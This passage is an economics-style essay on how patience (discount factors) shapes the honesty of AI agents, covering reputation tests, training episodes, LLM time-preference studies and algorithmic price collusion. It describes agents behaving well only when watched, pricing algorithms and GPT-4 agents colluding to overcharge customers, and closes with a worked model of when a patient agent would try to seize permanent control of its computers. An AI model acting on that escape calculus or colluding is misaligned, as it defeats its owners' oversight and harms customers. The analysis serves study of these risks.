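Zhang and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI agents that sell their labour. Their agent maximises its discounted lifetime profit, and can take many jobs at once and invest in its own skills. Their position paper includes no test, but in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2025) built a simulated market with eight language models from that year. In each of 100 rounds, an agent could either bid for work or train. Clients chose agents by price and public reputation.

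When Chiu and colleagues paid agents a flat fee per job, better work could earn an agent more only by improving its reputation. Agents trained more and clients were better off when pay depended on quality instead, so reputation alone had not motivated all the worthwhile training. A good reputation also did not reliably bring in work. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average rating, 3.36 out of 5, and 11% of the market, while GPT-OSS-120B took 15% with a nearly identical rating by bidding far lower. In the main experiments, the quality of work depended on skill and chance, so agents could not cheat, and the results are more about diligence in training than honesty.

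### Telling a good agent from a patient one

A clean record on small jobs rules out an incompetent agent, which would have failed, and a myopic one, which would have cheated. It doesn't show whether the agent is well disposed or patient, because either kind would have produced the same record.

A good record is enough for some customers. If the next job is as small as the earlier ones and the agent still has as much future business to lose, a patient opportunist will do the job as honestly as a committed agent would. The record is a poor guide once those conditions change, as on a last job or on one so valuable that the agent would gain more by cheating than it would lose in future business.

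Evidence that separates the two types has to come from situations where an opportunist would probably cheat. Suppose an opportunist would cheat 90% of the time on a job it believes is its last, and a committed agent never would. Seeing the agent act honestly on one such job raises the probability that it is committed from 10% to 53%, and a second raises it to 92%. The first 16 jobs in the earlier example did not raise it at all.

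An owner can test an agent by running many copies of it and putting each in what looks like a final round, whereas a person has only one last job with an employer. Other useful tests are to give the agent a job whose outcome it believes nobody will check, or a sudden large increase in the money it holds. The tester can stage these situations without risking real money. Inspecting the program might also help, if anyone could reliably read the agent's aims from it.

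All these tests depend on what the agent believes. An opportunist that suspects the last job is staged and the result recorded will think its future income is at stake, so it will be honest for the same reason it is on any small public job.

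## What discount factor does an AI agent have?

The calculations so far have taken δ as given. When one person owns and runs a stall, only that person's patience matters. With an AI agent, an owner collects the profit and a program does the work, so there is more than one candidate for δ. The program's training may weight later payoffs one way, and its answers to questions about money may suggest a different weighting.

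Suppose a translation agency runs an agent that does one job a day. The agent saves the agency 6 in computing costs by skipping a final check, but the client finds the errors 90 days later and takes away business worth 10. Whether the check is worth running depends on how much that later loss is worth today, and to whom.

### The owner's discount factor

If the agency can borrow and invest at 10% a year, losing 10 in 90 days is as bad as losing 9.77 today, so the agency wants the check. Hazard and Singh (2011), in *Intertemporal Discount Factors as a Measure of Trustworthiness in Electronic Commerce*, note that a person's discount factor may reflect patience while a firm's may reflect its cost of capital. A discount factor also changes with circumstances, and they give the example of a nearly bankrupt business that sells goods without checking them properly. If the agency has a 50% chance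 of closing within 90 days, the expected loss falls to 4.88 and the agency is better off skipping the check.

The owner can also outlast the program. A 1% daily chance of replacement cut the value of the daily trader's income from 3,830 to 97, but that assumes the income ends when the program is replaced. If the agency installs a new model and keeps its name, its clients and its bad reviews, it still has an income worth 3,830 to protect. Frequent upgrades then do little to weaken the owner's reason to want honest work.

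The owner's patience affects the work only through what the owner does, such as choosing a model, writing its instructions and checking the results. If an agency can't tell whether the agent ran the check, it can't directly make the agent act as patiently as the agency would. The person who gives the instructions may also be less patient than the firm, as when a manager expects to leave in two months and won't be there when the client complains.

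### The discount factor in training

Developers often refine language models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, and a grader scores the attempt. The grader may be a person, another model or a program that runs tests. An algorithm then adjusts the model to make the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. One attempt, from the first instruction to the last score, is called an episode.

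A reinforcement learning algorithm tries to raise the expected discounted sum of rewards over an episode. For language models, developers usually set the discount factor δ at or close to 1. Often the only reward comes at the end, after many steps, and a δ of 1 makes it count in full at every step. At δ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 would be worth only 0.00004 at the first of a thousand steps, so the algorithm would barely reinforce a good start.

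But the sum covers only one episode, so anything that happens later has a weight of zero, however high δ is within the episode. If the agency's agent was trained in episodes of one translation each, scored on delivery, a client who left 90 days later could not have affected any score. Training would have favoured the final check only where the grader was likely to notice the errors. In that case, the training δ is 1 within a job and 0 from one job to the next, and quoting either number alone would be misleading.

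A developer could make reputation matter within a training episode. The model might do 20 jobs in a row for simulated customers who can see its ratings, with its total income as the score. Careless work on the third job would reduce its income from the remaining 17. The developer would do better to end episodes at random, so that the model can't know which job is its last. Longer episodes cost more to run and make it harder to determine which steps earned the score.

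Training a model in short episodes doesn't prove that it is indifferent to what happens afterwards. Reinforcement learning rewards behaviour, whatever produces it, and a model that learned to check its work because graders penalised errors may keep checking when nobody is grading. The model has also learned from a vast amount of text in which people and firms worry about their reputations. But short episodes put no direct pressure on it to weigh next month's income against today's gain, and some safety researchers would rather keep it that way.

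This matters when the owner pays for the agent's mistakes. Suppose the agency has to refund the client. The objective that shaped the agent doesn't include this loss. The loss can affect the agent only if somebody acts on it, for example by rewriting the agent's instructions or adding similar cases to the next round of training. These steps may improve later work, but they wouldn't have deterred the agent beforehand unless it already gave some weight to being corrected after the job was over.

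### Asking models to choose between money now and money later

Researchers have also asked language models the questions that economists use to measure patience in people. In early results, the models looked very impatient. In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) offered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a choice between 1,000 tokens in a month and a larger number of tokens one to 36 months later. The larger number was equivalent to earning 5% to 200% annual interest. GPT-3.5's choices depended on the delay but not the amount. GPT-4 did respond to the amount, but its discount rates were well above those in studies of people.

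GPT-4 became more patient when Goli and Singh asked it to explain its reasoning before choosing, but it was still less patient than people. Both language models were also more patient in languages such as German and Mandarin, which can refer to the future without a special verb form. A trading agent whose patience depended on the language of its instructions would be hard to fit into any of the theoretical models above.

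Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, gave nine models a choice between $1,000 after a delay of between one month and 50 years and a smaller sum immediately. They first tested whether a model valued money less the later it came, and whether it preferred some money to none. Only three models passed, and all three discounted the future more heavily than people do.

### Two shapes of discounting

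Ross and colleagues used a hyperbolic curve instead of estimating a δ. On this curve, an amount A after a delay D is worth A/(1 + kD) today, so a higher k means less patience. Exponential discounting, which δ describes, has a constant discount rate, while hyperbolic discounting allows impatience to decrease as the delay gets longer (*Theory as data compression*, 2026).

The difference matters for honesty because a hyperbolic discounter can change its mind just because time has passed. With k = 0.013 per day, 60 in 30 days is worth 43 today, so the agent would rather have 50 now. If both dates are a year later, the 60 is worth 9.8 today and the 50 is worth 8.7, so the agent would rather wait for the 60. Similarly, it could prefer to be honest on every job from next year on, then prefer to cheat when next year arrives. The grim-trigger condition assumes a constant δ, which rules out such reversals.

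A measured k also can't simply replace δ in the earlier formulas, because the weights on this hyperbolic curve shrink so slowly that a steady income with no end has infinite value today. The value is finite only if there is some chance in each period that the income will stop.

### Measurements from 2026

More recent models look patient on a standard questionnaire. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave several of them 27 choices between a small sum today and a larger one later. Psychologists had used the same questions to compare heroin-dependent people with a control group. The last column of the table applies each k to the agency's loss of 10 after 90 days.

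| | k per day | Worth today of 10 in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 8.2 |
| People in the control group | 0.013 | 4.6 |
| People dependent on heroin | 0.025 | 3.1 |

The check costs 6, so an agent with any of the models' discount factors would run it, but one as impatient as the average person in the control group would not.

Part of the reversal since 2023 may come from which people the models are compared with. A k of 0.013 implies that a person would need a 475% return to wait a year. The human studies that Goli and Singh cite all found rates below 100%. With implied rates of 58% to 91%, the models would seem unremarkable compared with the people in those studies, but very impatient compared with a firm that borrows at 10%.

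A closer test did not support the low values of k. Rios-Sialer and colleagues varied the later sum in each of the 27 questions, up to 20 times the immediate sum, to find where the model's answer flipped. Qwen3-4B's answer flipped on 26 questions, with a median k of 0.018 and a maximum of 0.657. At the median k, the agency's future loss is worth 3.8, so the agent should skip the check, whereas the questionnaire result implied that it should run it. Qwen3-8B's answer flipped on only eight questions.

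Asking the models to reason first did not make their discount factors clear. Qwen3-4B then had a flip point on only ten questions, and it once chose $31 today over $620 in a week because immediate money "can be useful for immediate needs or opportunities". Qwen3-8B, told to answer as a heroin patient and to reason first, chose to wait on 22 of the 27 original questions. It once chose $54 in 117 days over $54 today, as an exercise in impulse control.

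Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested whether models' choices follow the pattern that discounting requires. One set of questions offered a choice between a smaller payment today and a payment of $25, $55 or $85 between 7 and 180 days later. In another set, both payments could be in the future. They used the answers to estimate how the chance of choosing the later payment depended on the delay and on the premium, which is the percentage by which the later payment exceeded the sooner one.

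Anyone who discounts at a steady rate needs a larger premium for a longer wait. At a daily δ of 0.999, the premium has to be 3% for 30 days and 20% for 180. Most of the models that Tak and colleagues tested did not show this pattern, and Qwen3-4B needed a smaller premium for a longer wait, which no positive discount rate can produce. Qwen3-8B was the clearest exception, but even its trade-off between delay and premium changed when the researchers switched its reasoning mode on or off.

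These were small and medium-sized open models, and the leading commercial models may well be more orderly. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave 30 models, some of them commercial, a different choice, between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. Many versions of the prompt also set a time horizon. With a horizon of one, two or five years, only the $20,000 could arrive in time. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 chose the $20,000 every time in these cases. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of the small Qwen model, chose it about half the time, mostly by picking whichever option was listed first.

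An owner can therefore tell some strong models how far ahead to look and expect them to apply the instruction to a simple choice, but this doesn't show that the models have a settled preference of their own. When the prompt gave no horizon, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always took the ten-year option if it was listed second, but only about 20% of the time if it was listed first. The Claude models may also have passed the test by following a rule of thumb, choosing the early payment for any horizon under ten years, which worked badly at longer horizons.

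Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked for the preference inside Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Using the model's internal activity at one layer, a simple classifier could tell short-term from long-term options with 99% accuracy. Adding a fixed pattern of numbers to the activity at a nearby layer multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by 3.4, but adding a somewhat stronger version made the model's writing worse. The researchers call the evidence for this kind of control suggestive. If it holds up, anyone with access to a model's internals could adjust how patient its answers are without customers being able to tell.

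### Why these answers may not predict conduct

A person who takes $31 today gives up a larger sum later, but a language model that answers "today" doesn't receive or give up any money, and neither answer makes it wait. Its answer may reflect what people in its training text tend to say about money, or what a sensible adviser would recommend.

The reasons a model states are not a reliable guide either. Rios-Sialer and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B once wrote that it would prefer $14 today, then answered "later". The model's role also matters. In tests of attitudes to risk and loss, Ross and colleagues found that GPT-4 behaved differently when playing a person of a certain age than when advising one. An agent working for an agency has yet another role, with instructions and a task that the questionnaire doesn't include.

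Even a model that gives stable, patient answers to the questionnaire might skip the agency's check. The questionnaire states both sums and both dates, but at work the agent would have to realise for itself that skipping the check could lose a client in 90 days.

A more direct test would give the agent a real task with a tempting shortcut and change only the prospect of future business. The client could be a regular in half the trials and a one-time customer in the other half. If the agent took the shortcut less often with regulars, its conduct would be somewhat sensitive to future payoffs. If it behaved equally well with both, its good behaviour would not depend on δ. Experimenters can run a similar test by changing the continuation probability in a repeated game.

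### Working out δ from an agent's dealings

Hazard and Singh doubt that direct questions would work in a market, where sellers have reason to seem patient. They propose inferring a seller's discount factor from what it does, and using the result to judge how far to trust it. Intuitively, they expect a shop for local residents to sell better goods than a tourist trap.

We can call one agent more trustworthy than another if, other things equal, it would give up more to keep a promise. If we also assume that an agent's payoffs add up over time, and that its choices stay the same when every payoff is moved earlier or later by the same amount of time, then the weight on a payoff must change by a constant factor δ per period. This is exponential discounting. Keeping a promise means giving something up now for a return later, so an agent with a higher δ will give up more to keep one, and ranking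 agents by trustworthiness is the same as ranking them by δ.

The theorem is less surprising than it sounds, because Hazard and Singh also assume that agents keep a promise only when doing so maximises their own payoff. This rules out honesty for its own sake, so if agents have equal costs and prospects, patience is almost the only thing that could make one more reliable than another.

The method reverses the grim-trigger calculation to infer the discount factor δ from the seller's behaviour. In their example, a seller charges $5 for an item that costs $4 to make well and $1 to make badly. A cheated buyer will warn three regular customers, each worth $1 of profit per period. Cheating gains the seller $3 today but loses it $3 in every later period, so it is profitable only if δ is below 1/2. A buyer who receives a good item can therefore conclude that δ is at least 1/2, and one who receives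 a bad item that it is at most 1/2. If the buyer initially considered every value of δ equally likely, its best estimate becomes 3/4 after a good item or 1/4 after a bad one.

Buyers can pool such findings. If another buyer's experience shows that δ is at most 7/8, the estimate becomes the midpoint of the remaining range, 11/16. Hazard and Singh apply this to a $10 item that costs $7 to make well and $4 to make badly, where cheating a buyer would drive away one regular customer. The seller should deliver the good item, because cheating would gain it $3 but lose it $3 per period, which is worth $6.60 at δ = 11/16. Hazard and Singh reverse their own inequality and conclude that the seller will cheat.

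The buyer can still use the estimate to avoid a sale where cheating is more tempting. Suppose the seller offers a $100 chair that costs $90 to make well and $20 to make badly, and cheating would again lose the seller one customer. Cheating gains $70 once and loses $10 in each later period, so honesty pays only if δ is at least 7/8. A seller whose δ is known to be between 1/2 and 7/8 will probably cheat. This is an advantage over an ordinary star rating, which would apply the seller's reputation from the $5 item to the chair without adjustment.

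A seller's price cuts can also reveal its patience. A seller who doesn't know what a buyer will pay can start high and cut the price until the buyer accepts. An impatient seller cuts faster. Suppose the buyer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum, and the buyer accepts the first price at or below that limit. In Hazard and Singh's solution, the seller then cuts the price by the same fraction c every period, and its discount factor is δ = 1 − [c/(1 − c)]².

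| Price cut each period | Implied δ |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 40% | 0.56 |
| 30% | 0.82 |
| 20% | 0.94 |
| 10% | 0.99 |

Hazard and Singh count it as a strength that a discount factor learned in one kind of dealing carries over to others, but this is doubtful for AI agents. If the owner wrote the pricing rule, slow price cuts reveal the owner's patience. Whether the agent runs its final check may depend on habits from training that are unrelated to that rule. The buyer would then be using the owner's δ to predict the agent's conduct.

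Buyers who use this method can also mistake other traits for patience or impatience. If a seller dislikes cheating as much as losing $4, it will deliver the good $5 item even at δ = 0, and its buyers will still infer a δ of at least 1/2. This mistake does little harm as long as the dislike persists and outweighs the temptation to cheat. An agent that tries to do good work but often fails will look impatient unless buyers account for its ability.

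A more dangerous mistake is to trust a patient agent where nobody can see what it does. Hazard and Singh accept that a thief may have a high discount factor if it expects to escape punishment. They add that if nobody can tell an agent that is altruistic only when watched from one that is always altruistic, no objective trust system could measure the difference.

Hazard and Singh allow an agent's discount factor to change slowly, and say that a new owner or a planned exit from the market could shift it. When an owner replaces the agent's model, old evidence about prices may still be useful if the owner still sets them, but old evidence about how carefully the agent does each job may not be.

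## Do learning algorithms discover cooperation, and who benefits?

In Q-learning, an older and simpler kind of reinforcement learning, the programmer sets the discount factor δ, whereas nobody can simply look up a language model's discount factor. Experimenters can change δ, let two Q-learning programs play each other, and see whether more patient programs cooperate more.

### How Q-learning works

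A Q-learning program keeps a table with a row for each situation it can be in and a column for each action. If it plays the dataset swap and remembers only the last round, it needs four rows, one for each combination of its own last choice and its partner's, and two columns, for cooperating and defecting. Each entry, or Q-value, estimates the discounted income the program will earn if it takes that action in that situation and chooses as well as it can afterwards.

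The program learns by repeating four steps.

1. It finds the row for its current situation.
2. It usually takes the action with the highest entry, but sometimes picks one at random. These random choices, known as exploration, give it experience of actions that its table rates as poor. Programmers usually make them rarer as training goes on.
3. It collects its payoff and moves to a new situation.
4. It corrects the one entry it has just used:

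new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (payoff + δ × highest value in the new situation).

The learning rate α controls how far a single experience moves the estimate, and δ controls how much the new situation counts.

Suppose α = 0.15 and δ = 0.9, both agents cooperated last time, and the program's entry for cooperating again is 10, the higher of the two in that row. Both cooperate again, so the program earns 2 and returns to the same situation. The entry becomes 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × (2 + 0.9 × 10) = 10.15. If both keep cooperating, the entry climbs towards 20, the value of earning 2 in every round. At δ = 0 it would fall towards 2.

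The program has no model of its partner and does no planning, so it can learn that cheating reduces its later payoffs only by cheating and then earning little for a while against a partner that defects. Over many rounds, the δ term factors the low value of that situation into the entry for cheating, but if δ = 0, that value has no effect on the entry.

A program learning alone in an unchanging environment will find the best policy under fairly mild conditions. That guarantee doesn't hold when two programs learn together, because each is part of the other's environment and keeps changing.

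### Algorithms in the prisoner's dilemma

Kasberger and colleagues trained pairs of Q-learning programs on the game that Dal Bó and Fréchette had given to students in New York. The reward R for mutual cooperation was again 32, 40 or 48, and δ took four values between 0.50 and 0.95.

Each pair played until neither program's preferred actions had changed for 100 million rounds, up to a limit of a billion rounds. The researchers then switched learning off and counted how often the programs cooperated over the next 1,000 rounds. They ran 1,000 pairs for each combination of R and δ. To compare the programs with people, they used data from earlier experiments and, where data were missing, ran new ones with 240 participants.

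| Share of choices that were cooperative | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.50, algorithms | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| δ = 0.50, people | 8% | 21% | 45% |
| δ = 0.75, algorithms | 0% | 0.4% | 31% |
| δ = 0.75, people | 19% | 60% | 68% |
| δ = 0.90, algorithms | 9% | 39% | 66% |
| δ = 0.90, people | 36% | 80% | 89% |
| δ = 0.95, algorithms | 38% | 55% | 60% |
| δ = 0.95, people | 52% | 83% | 88% |

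The algorithms mostly cooperated more when δ was higher, as the theory predicts, but they needed a much higher δ than people did. With R = 40, cooperation is an equilibrium once δ reaches 0.40 and risk-dominant once it reaches about 0.61. At δ = 0.75, people cooperated 60% of the time and the algorithms almost never did. People cooperated more than the algorithms in all twelve cases, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. The figures for people even include their early games, when they were still learning.

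The algorithms also cooperated differently from people. With R at 40 or 48 and δ at 0.90 or more, between 83% and 95% of people played tit-for-tat, grim trigger or a close variant. The algorithms hardly ever learned grim trigger. At R = 48, their most common strategy was what Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift-lose-shift, which cooperates only after a round in which both sides defected. Two programs that play it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The strategy became more common as δ rose from 0.90 to 0.95, which is why cooperation fell from 66% to 60%.

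This strategy is a mistake, because a program would earn more by always defecting against a partner using it. When R = 48, two programs using the strategy alternate between earning 48 points each for mutual cooperation and 25 for mutual defection, an average of 36.5. A program that always defected would alternate between 50 for defecting alone and 25 for mutual defection, an average of 37.5. The programs can fail to learn this because some of their stored values are out of date. The value for the situation after a lone defection may date from when both programs nearly always defected, so it is too low, and nothing corrects it once exploration stops. When the researchers kept exploration at 5% or more throughout, the strategy became less common but didn't disappear.

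Each program in these tests trained with only one partner. When Kasberger and colleagues instead rotated partners within groups of ten, as experimenters do with people, cooperation stayed below 10% unless δ was 0.95 and R at least 40. Most of the remaining cooperation came from grim trigger. Training also took longer in these groups, so changing partners may not be the only cause of the lower cooperation.

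### When customers pay for the cooperation

Two agents that cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma are both better off. If they are competing sellers, their customers may pay for it.

Suppose a translation costs 10 to produce, and 100 customers are willing to pay amounts spread evenly between 10 and 30. If competition pushes the price down to 10, all of them buy, and they gain 1,000 in total. Sellers earn the most by charging 20. At that price, only 50 customers buy, gaining 250 in total, and the sellers make 500. Customers are 750 worse off than at the competitive price. Sellers receive 500 of that, and the other 250 is lost because half the translations are never produced.

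If two sellers share this market at a price of 20, each earns 250 per period. Either could charge 19.99, take every customer and earn almost 500. If the other plays grim trigger, the price then drops to 10 for good and neither makes any further profit. Keeping the price high is worthwhile if 250/(1 − δ) is at least 500, so δ must be at least 1/2.

With n equal sellers, each gets a share 1/n of the monopoly profit and could take all of it once by undercutting. The condition becomes

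(1/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

| Number of sellers | Critical δ for holding the monopoly price |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.99 |

The same condition implies that at most 1/(1 − δ) sellers can hold the price. This limit is also the present value of a steady income of 1. Sellers who set prices once a year and discount at 10% could sustain a cartel of up to 11. If they set prices daily and each has a 1% chance of replacement per day, the limit is about 97. Frequent dealings and patience, which made the translation agent more honest with its customers, also make it easier for a group of such agents to overcharge them.

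Meeting the condition only makes a cartel possible. Competitive pricing is also an equilibrium, and sellers who can't talk to each other might never reach the high price. Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements, on the view that people rarely manage to collude without them.

### Pricing algorithms that learn to charge more

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether Q-learning programs would reach high prices without an agreement. Their two sellers offer similar but not identical products that cost 1 to make. In a single round, each would charge about 1.47 in equilibrium, and a monopolist would charge about 1.92. Each program chooses among 15 prices based on what both sellers charged in the previous round, so its table of estimated values has 225 rows and 3,375 entries. It starts with no information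 about demand and can't send messages. In the main experiment, the discount factor δ is 0.95.

The measure of success was the profit gain, which is 0% at the competitive profit and 100% at the monopoly profit. The average across 1,000 sessions was 85%, and it stayed between 70% and 90% for a wide range of learning and exploration rates.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, because the programs might have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. To test this, Calvano and colleagues switched off exploration, forced one program to undercut for a single period, and then let both continue with the strategies they had learned. The rival cut its price in the next period, and both prices then gradually rose again, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut lost money for the program that made it in more than 95% of cases. The researchers concluded that the programs had learned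 to collude in the economist's sense, with punishment for undercutting.

The profit gain fell smoothly as δ was lowered, from over 80% to 16% at δ = 0.35, which supports this reading. The coarse price grid alone could produce a gain of about 12%, so very little of that 16% needs another explanation. Programs with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish, also earned only slightly more than competitive profits. But the fall began well above δ = 0.40, the grim-trigger threshold for this market, and the profit gain rose a little again below 0.35.

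Adding sellers weakened collusion but did not end it. The profit gain was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four, and more exploration raised the figure for three to about 75%. When one seller had lower costs, the less efficient seller took more than its share of the extra profit, so customers were paying partly to support a firm that would have been smaller under competition.

The main practical doubt is that the programs took hundreds of thousands of periods to settle, which would mean years of real trading even if prices changed every few minutes. Firms could train their programs in simulation first, but much of that training would not carry over to a new rival. When Calvano and colleagues paired programs from different sessions, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then mostly recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time.

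### Do the algorithms really deter each other?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market, again with δ = 0.95, and then froze them. The average price was about 1.78, some 20% above the competitive price. The rival again responded to a forced price cut by cutting its own price, in 99% of pairs, and the one-period undercut lost money in 92%.

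They then calculated the best possible plan against each partner's frozen table, including what to charge during and after any price war. This plan earned 17.5% more on average than the program's learned behaviour. In all but one of the 1,024 pairs, at least one program could have gained by departing from what it had learned.

The two results are compatible because they involve different behaviour after the undercut. In the original test, the cheater immediately goes back to its learned table and loses money in the price war that follows. An optimising seller would undercut and then choose its most profitable reply to each price the rival set. The rival's learned reaction deters the first kind of cheating but not the second.

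Other tests suggest that the price war isn't a response to cheating. When the researchers forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, a friendly move, the rival cut its price in 94% of pairs. Epivent and Lambin had found the same reaction in earlier work. The return to high prices is also weaker evidence than it looks. In 89% of pairs, the two tables lead back to the same prices, or the same short cycle of prices, from every one of the 225 possible situations, so the return happens whatever caused the disturbance.

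Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also tested each program against a scripted seller that played grim trigger and started with a high price. A program that had learned to take the threat of punishment into account should not have undercut that price, but 77% did so within four periods and permanently lost the high price. When the researchers matched frozen programs with programs from other training runs, the average price fell from 0.67 to 0.13, on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

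Part of the audit's 17.5% gain comes from unfinished learning. Most of its pairs trained for a fixed two million steps, but in five pairs trained to the original stopping rule, the best plan gained 10.4%. The calculation also assumes that the partner never adapts, and prolonged undercutting might be less profitable against a partner that was still learning. A rule that punishes every departure, upward or downward, can also be part of a valid equilibrium.

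More importantly, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso never changed δ. Their account doesn't explain why profits collapsed when Calvano and colleagues lowered it or removed the programs' memory. *Algorithmic Collusion*, a reply by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues to an earlier critique by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, maintained that programs which explore at random learn "genuinely collusive strategies". The audit makes that hard to accept for the trained programs, at least if "genuine" means that a capable seller would find cheating unprofitable. Punishment could still have helped the programs reach high prices during training.

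A regulator that thinks threats keep prices high would search each program for a rule that punishes price cuts. If high prices are instead a habit learned by one pair of programs, it would do better to disturb the pairing, for example by making it easier for a new seller to enter. That might work only for a while, since the programs studied by Calvano and colleagues learned to collude with new partners when they could keep learning.

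### High prices with no threat behind them

Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026) proved in *Learning to Charge More* that Q-learning sellers can get stuck at a high price without punishing anybody. Suppose every entry in the two translation agents' tables starts at zero, and both agents happen to charge 20 throughout their exploration. The entry for 20 rises above zero, while the entry for 19.99 stays at zero because neither agent has tried it. When exploration ends, each agent chooses the price with the highest entry, so it keeps charging 20 and never tries 19.99, which would have earned it almost twice as much.

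This argument applies to any price that earns some profit, not just 20. Two sellers could also get stuck at a price just above cost, so whether customers pay 20 or 11 depends on chance during exploration. The argument doesn't require patience either, because an untried price would still have an entry of zero at δ = 0.

Chica and colleagues calculate a lower limit on the probability of getting stuck, based on one lucky sequence of choices. This shows that getting stuck is possible but gives little information about how often it happens. In the main experiment of Calvano and colleagues, the program tried each entry about 20 times through random exploration alone, so it did try undercutting. But most of those trials came early, when the rival was also choosing largely at random, so they measured the profit from undercutting a rival that behaved quite differently from the one the program ended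 up with.

Chica and colleagues also describe tables that produce grim trigger, which is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if δ is high enough. The same learning rule can therefore produce either a real threat or a habit that any competent rival could exploit.

Several other experiments have produced high prices where threats were impossible. Calvano and colleagues discuss a 2008 study by Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak, in which Q-learning firms chose how much to produce. Firms with δ = 0 and no memory restricted output even more than patient firms with memory, although the theory gives them no reason to restrict it at all. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cite work by Hansen and colleagues in which the programs could not punish, yet prices still ended up above the competitive level. They also cite a result from Asker, Fershtman and Pakes on myopic programs, whose prices fell to the competitive level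 once they also updated the values of prices they had not charged.

That last result suggests that missing information caused the overcharging, since the programs stopped when they could see what a lower price would have earned. It doesn't show whether the same is true of patient programs with a memory. In the market that Calvano and colleagues studied, programs that were myopic or had no memory earned little extra, so whatever keeps prices high without patience must depend heavily on design details.

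### Language models as price setters

A firm could now ask a language model to set its prices. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested agents built on GPT-4 in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues had used. The agents saw past prices and profits and wrote notes to themselves for later periods. Without being told to collude, they reached prices well above the competitive level within hundreds of periods, instead of the hundreds of thousands that earlier algorithms had needed. Slow learning had made algorithmic collusion seem less of a practical risk, and this result removes much of that reassurance.

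Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions had large effects. Agents charged less, though still more than competitive sellers would, when reminded that a lower price usually sells more. Fish and colleagues also found that agents kept prices up partly to avoid starting a price war. This looks more like the reasoning in the theory than anything in a Q-table, since an agent can avoid a price war it has never experienced. But a language model may have learned from its training text that price wars are bad for business, and may repeat this whether or not its rival would retaliate.

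These experiments had no δ. The model was instructed to seek long-run profit and had to interpret that phrase itself. It is an open question whether a language model would charge less if told that its firm was about to close. In an earlier version of their paper, Kasberger and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma did not vary with δ, but that model is now several generations old.

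### Foresight or the mechanics of learning?

In Q-learning, δ affects both the weight on later payoffs, as in the theory, and how fast the program learns. Calvano and colleagues point out that, once the values have settled, the latest payoff contributes a share of about α(1 − δ) to a Q-table entry. With α = 0.15, that share is 0.75% at δ = 0.95 and 9.75% at δ = 0.35. The less patient program therefore overwrites its experience thirteen times faster, which does harm while its rival is still experimenting.

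They suspect that this is why the profit gain rose again at very low δ, where theory predicts no collusion. The profit gain also starts to fall as δ gets very close to 1, where Q-learning is known to work badly. An experimenter could partly separate the two effects by changing α along with δ to keep α(1 − δ) constant. At a δ of 0.35, α would have to be about 0.012 instead of 0.15 to match the speed at a δ of 0.95.

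Settings unrelated to patience can matter just as much. The next table shows cooperation among Kasberger and colleagues' programs with δ fixed at 0.95. Only the amount of exploration differs between the rows.

| Random trials of each entry, on average | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 38% | 55% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 8% | 85% | 91% |

With more exploration, the programs cooperated slightly more than people did at R = 40 and R = 48, and far less at R = 32. In the games most favourable to cooperation, about 70% of programs always defected when the learning rate, α, was 0.05, compared with about 20% at higher rates. Predicting whether two programs would cooperate therefore required knowing these settings as well as the payoffs and δ.

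So δ works partly as the theory describes, but the program applies it to a record of past income. If the program has tried cheating often enough against a partner whose behaviour has settled, that record predicts future income fairly well, and a high δ makes the program account for the losses from retaliation. If the record is sparse or out of date, a higher δ only gives more weight to a wrong number. The program may then cooperate when cheating would earn more, or cheat a partner that would have rewarded cooperation for years.

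## Does a longer horizon make a powerful AI agent safer?

In the earlier examples, a cheat gains today and loses later, when customers leave or a partner retaliates. A powerful agent might be able to take a single action that ends its need for customers, partners or an owner. For example, if an AI agent gained permanent control of the computers it runs on, nobody could punish it by refusing to deal with it. In that case, a patient agent may be more dangerous than an impatient one.

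### A prize that comes later

Suppose an agent earns an honest income of h in every period. It can instead make one attempt at independence, giving up that period's income and paying a cost of c. If the attempt succeeds, which happens with probability p, the agent gets X in every later period. If the attempt fails, the owner deletes the agent, which then gets nothing more.

Honesty is worth h/(1 − δ), and the attempt is worth pδX/(1 − δ) − c. Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that the attempt pays if

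pδX − (1 − δ)c > h.

If h = 1, c = 1, X = 5 and p = 0.25, the left-hand side is 2.25δ − 1, which exceeds 1 only if δ is above about 0.89. At δ = 0.8, honesty is worth 5 and the attempt is worth 4, so the agent stays honest. At δ = 0.95, honesty is worth 20 and the attempt is worth 22.75, so the agent makes the attempt.

Patience usually favours honesty because dishonesty brings its gains first and its losses later. An attempt at independence reverses that order. It lowers the agent's payoff by 2 now, including the lost income, and any gain comes later, so patience makes the attempt more attractive.

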